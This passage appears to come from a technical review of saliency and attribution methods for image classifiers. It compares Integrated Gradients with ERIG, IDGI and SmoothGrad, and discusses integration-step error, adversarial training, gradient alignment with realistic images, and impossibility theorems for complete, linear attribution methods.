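The next table shows ERIG's results on two of the networks. IDGI is an earlier method whose weights are proportional to the squared gradients. The insertion score uses only the ranking of the pixels. The overlap score scales each map to between 0 and 1, compares the pixels above a threshold with the object's outline, and averages the result over many thresholds. Higher is better for both scores.

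| Method | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, overlap | MobileNetV4, insertion | MobileNetV4, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 0.077 | 0.136 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.412 | 0.162 |

Across six networks and three ranking scores, ERIG's average lead over the next-best method was only 0.44%, and the methods' spreads of scores across images overlapped heavily, so ranking scores barely separate the best methods. They do separate ERIG from IG in many cases, most clearly on MobileNetV4, although IG ranked first on one of the three scores for ResNet101.

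The overlap scores rank the methods very differently, partly because they depend on the spread of values in a map. If a few pixels are far brighter than the rest, most thresholds select almost nothing, even when those pixels lie on the object. IDGI squares the gradients, which produces such maps and probably explains its low overlap.

SmoothGrad's insertion score was less than half of IG's on both networks. But Martino and Tschiatschek had found that SmoothGrad did better than IG on all six of their networks, including a ResNet-101. The reversal suggests that test details, such as the noise level or the treatment of signs, can matter as much as the choice of method.

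Myana and colleagues also report that ERIG's maps change far less than IG's when they add slight noise to the image. On ResNet101, the largest change in the map, relative to the size of the map and of the noise, fell from 30.3 to 1.07. But nearly equal weights make stability easy to achieve, since a completely uniform map would hardly change.

### Too few steps

No fixed number of integration steps is enough for every network. Cui and Fan attributed a VGG network's logit to the values in its first group of layers for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured how far the attributions were from adding up correctly. The error was 9.3 with one step and 0.18 with 256.

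Integrated Gradients was much harder to compute accurately for DETR. The calculation used 256 steps for 1,194 photographs and was repeated with 2,000 steps whenever the error exceeded half of the difference to be explained. Attributing the class probability to features from the middle of the network still left an error of 0.27, which is large because a probability can't exceed 1. The error was 0.03 for features closer to the output.

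The usual check, adding up the attributions, can also miss errors. If one pixel's attribution is too high by 5 and another's is too low by 5, the total is still correct.

For ordinary classifiers, however, numerical error seems unlikely to be a main cause of the low scores. *Playing the Network Backward* tested IG with four step counts, and even the best of them scored below SmoothGrad. Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps for both IG and Guided IG, so the step count alone can't explain the difference between them.

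### Changing the network instead of the formula

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) left IG unchanged and used adversarial training on the network. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered images. They tested IG on 1,000 images per data set that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network classified correctly. The removal score is based on ROAD, and higher is better.

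| Data set | IG removal score, ordinary | IG removal score, adversarial | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 96.3% | 70.8% |

IG's score rose by about a fifth on the two photo datasets, but accuracy fell sharply. The maps also concentrated on fewer pixels. The comparison isn't exact, because two networks can react differently to missing pixels however the pixels are ranked. Still, it suggests that IG scores poorly partly because of the network it describes.

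The model $f = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ shows how redundancy could be responsible. Ordinary training can't determine $k$ if the two pixels are always equal. The weights are $1+k$ and $-k$. An altered image in which the pixels differ can change the score by an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{(1+k)^2 + k^2},$$

if we limit the total length of the alteration. This is smallest at $k = -\tfrac12$, where both weights are ½. Adversarial training therefore favours equal weights, and IG then divides the credit equally. Bhusal and colleagues limited the change in each pixel separately, which rules out weights such as 11 and −10 but allows 1 and 0.

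Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a real network's gradient lies along directions in which natural images vary. They generated 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits with a model that has only 10 degrees of freedom, so they could calculate the directions that lead from each digit to other realistic digits. They then divided the length of the gradient's component along those directions by the gradient's total length.

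A random direction has a share of about 0.1. The gradient of an ordinary network had a share of 0.31, so roughly nine-tenths of its squared length pointed towards unrealistic images. Adversarial training raised the gradient's share to 0.68. IG had a larger share than the plain gradient on all six data sets examined, but the effect of adversarial training was measured only for the gradient.

They also found that an ordinary network's share rises early in training and then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. They proved that a classifier can make no errors while its gradient points entirely away from realistic images for almost half of the data.

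Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) show in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for very small random changes to an image, the share of the output's squared variation that comes from unrealistic directions equals the share of the gradient's squared length in those directions. A network's gradients therefore lie along realistic directions exactly when the network is robust, meaning insensitive, to unrealistic changes. In the model with two equal pixels, the unrealistic share is 99.8% when $k = 10$.

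This is good evidence for the redundancy part of the correlation account, because the unconstrained directions exist only if pixels depend on one another. It doesn't prove that redundancy causes IG's low scores, since adversarial training may also make gradients fluctuate less and change how the network saturates. Bhusal and colleagues didn't measure how much of IG lay along realistic directions, so we can't tell which change raised the removal scores. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random map along realistic directions looks well structured even though it has nothing to do with the network.

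Robust training can determine the otherwise arbitrary weights on redundant pixels, but it can't remove a suppressor pixel's weight without making the classifier less accurate. Srinivas and colleagues state a theorem that the best possible classifier has gradients only on the pixels that carry the signal, and not on distractors, which they define as the part of an image that is independent of the label. The theorem needs a further condition, for example that the distractor is also independent of the signal pixels within each class. Without one, the earlier suppressor example contradicts it, because the noise pixel is independent of the label but its gradient is not zero.

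### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to both IG and the Shapley value. Suppose a user wants to tell from a pixel's attribution whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, which here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. In the worst case over all models, any rule for turning attributions into answers does no better than a coin toss: its chance of being right when the score rises and its chance of being right when the score falls add up to at most 1.

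The proof is easy to follow with one pixel. Let its value be 0.8 and the baseline 0. Both of the following models score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the image:

- Model A rises between 0.7 and 0.9.
- Model B falls between 0.7 and 0.9.

Completeness forces an attribution of 0.5 in both cases, so we can't tell from the attribution which model we have. By linearity, the argument also holds for images with many pixels, because we can add pixels that the model ignores without changing the first pixel's attribution.

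The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user asks about, so that a model's slope can change between the baseline and that range. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions are correct. The plain gradient is not complete, and it is correct for small enough changes.

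A worst-case result over all models may not apply to the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight data sets, three of which contained images. They measured how well attribution methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. On images, IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than IG and SHAP. The image test was small, with 20 images per data set and a sample of 10 pixels, and it used only 20 steps for IG.

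Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which directly tests whether the model depends on that feature but can take many evaluations. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

The theorem doesn't explain low scores on removal tests, which measure the effect of changing a pixel all the way to a replacement value. In the one-pixel example, the attribution of 0.5 is exactly how much either model's score falls when the pixel returns to the baseline.
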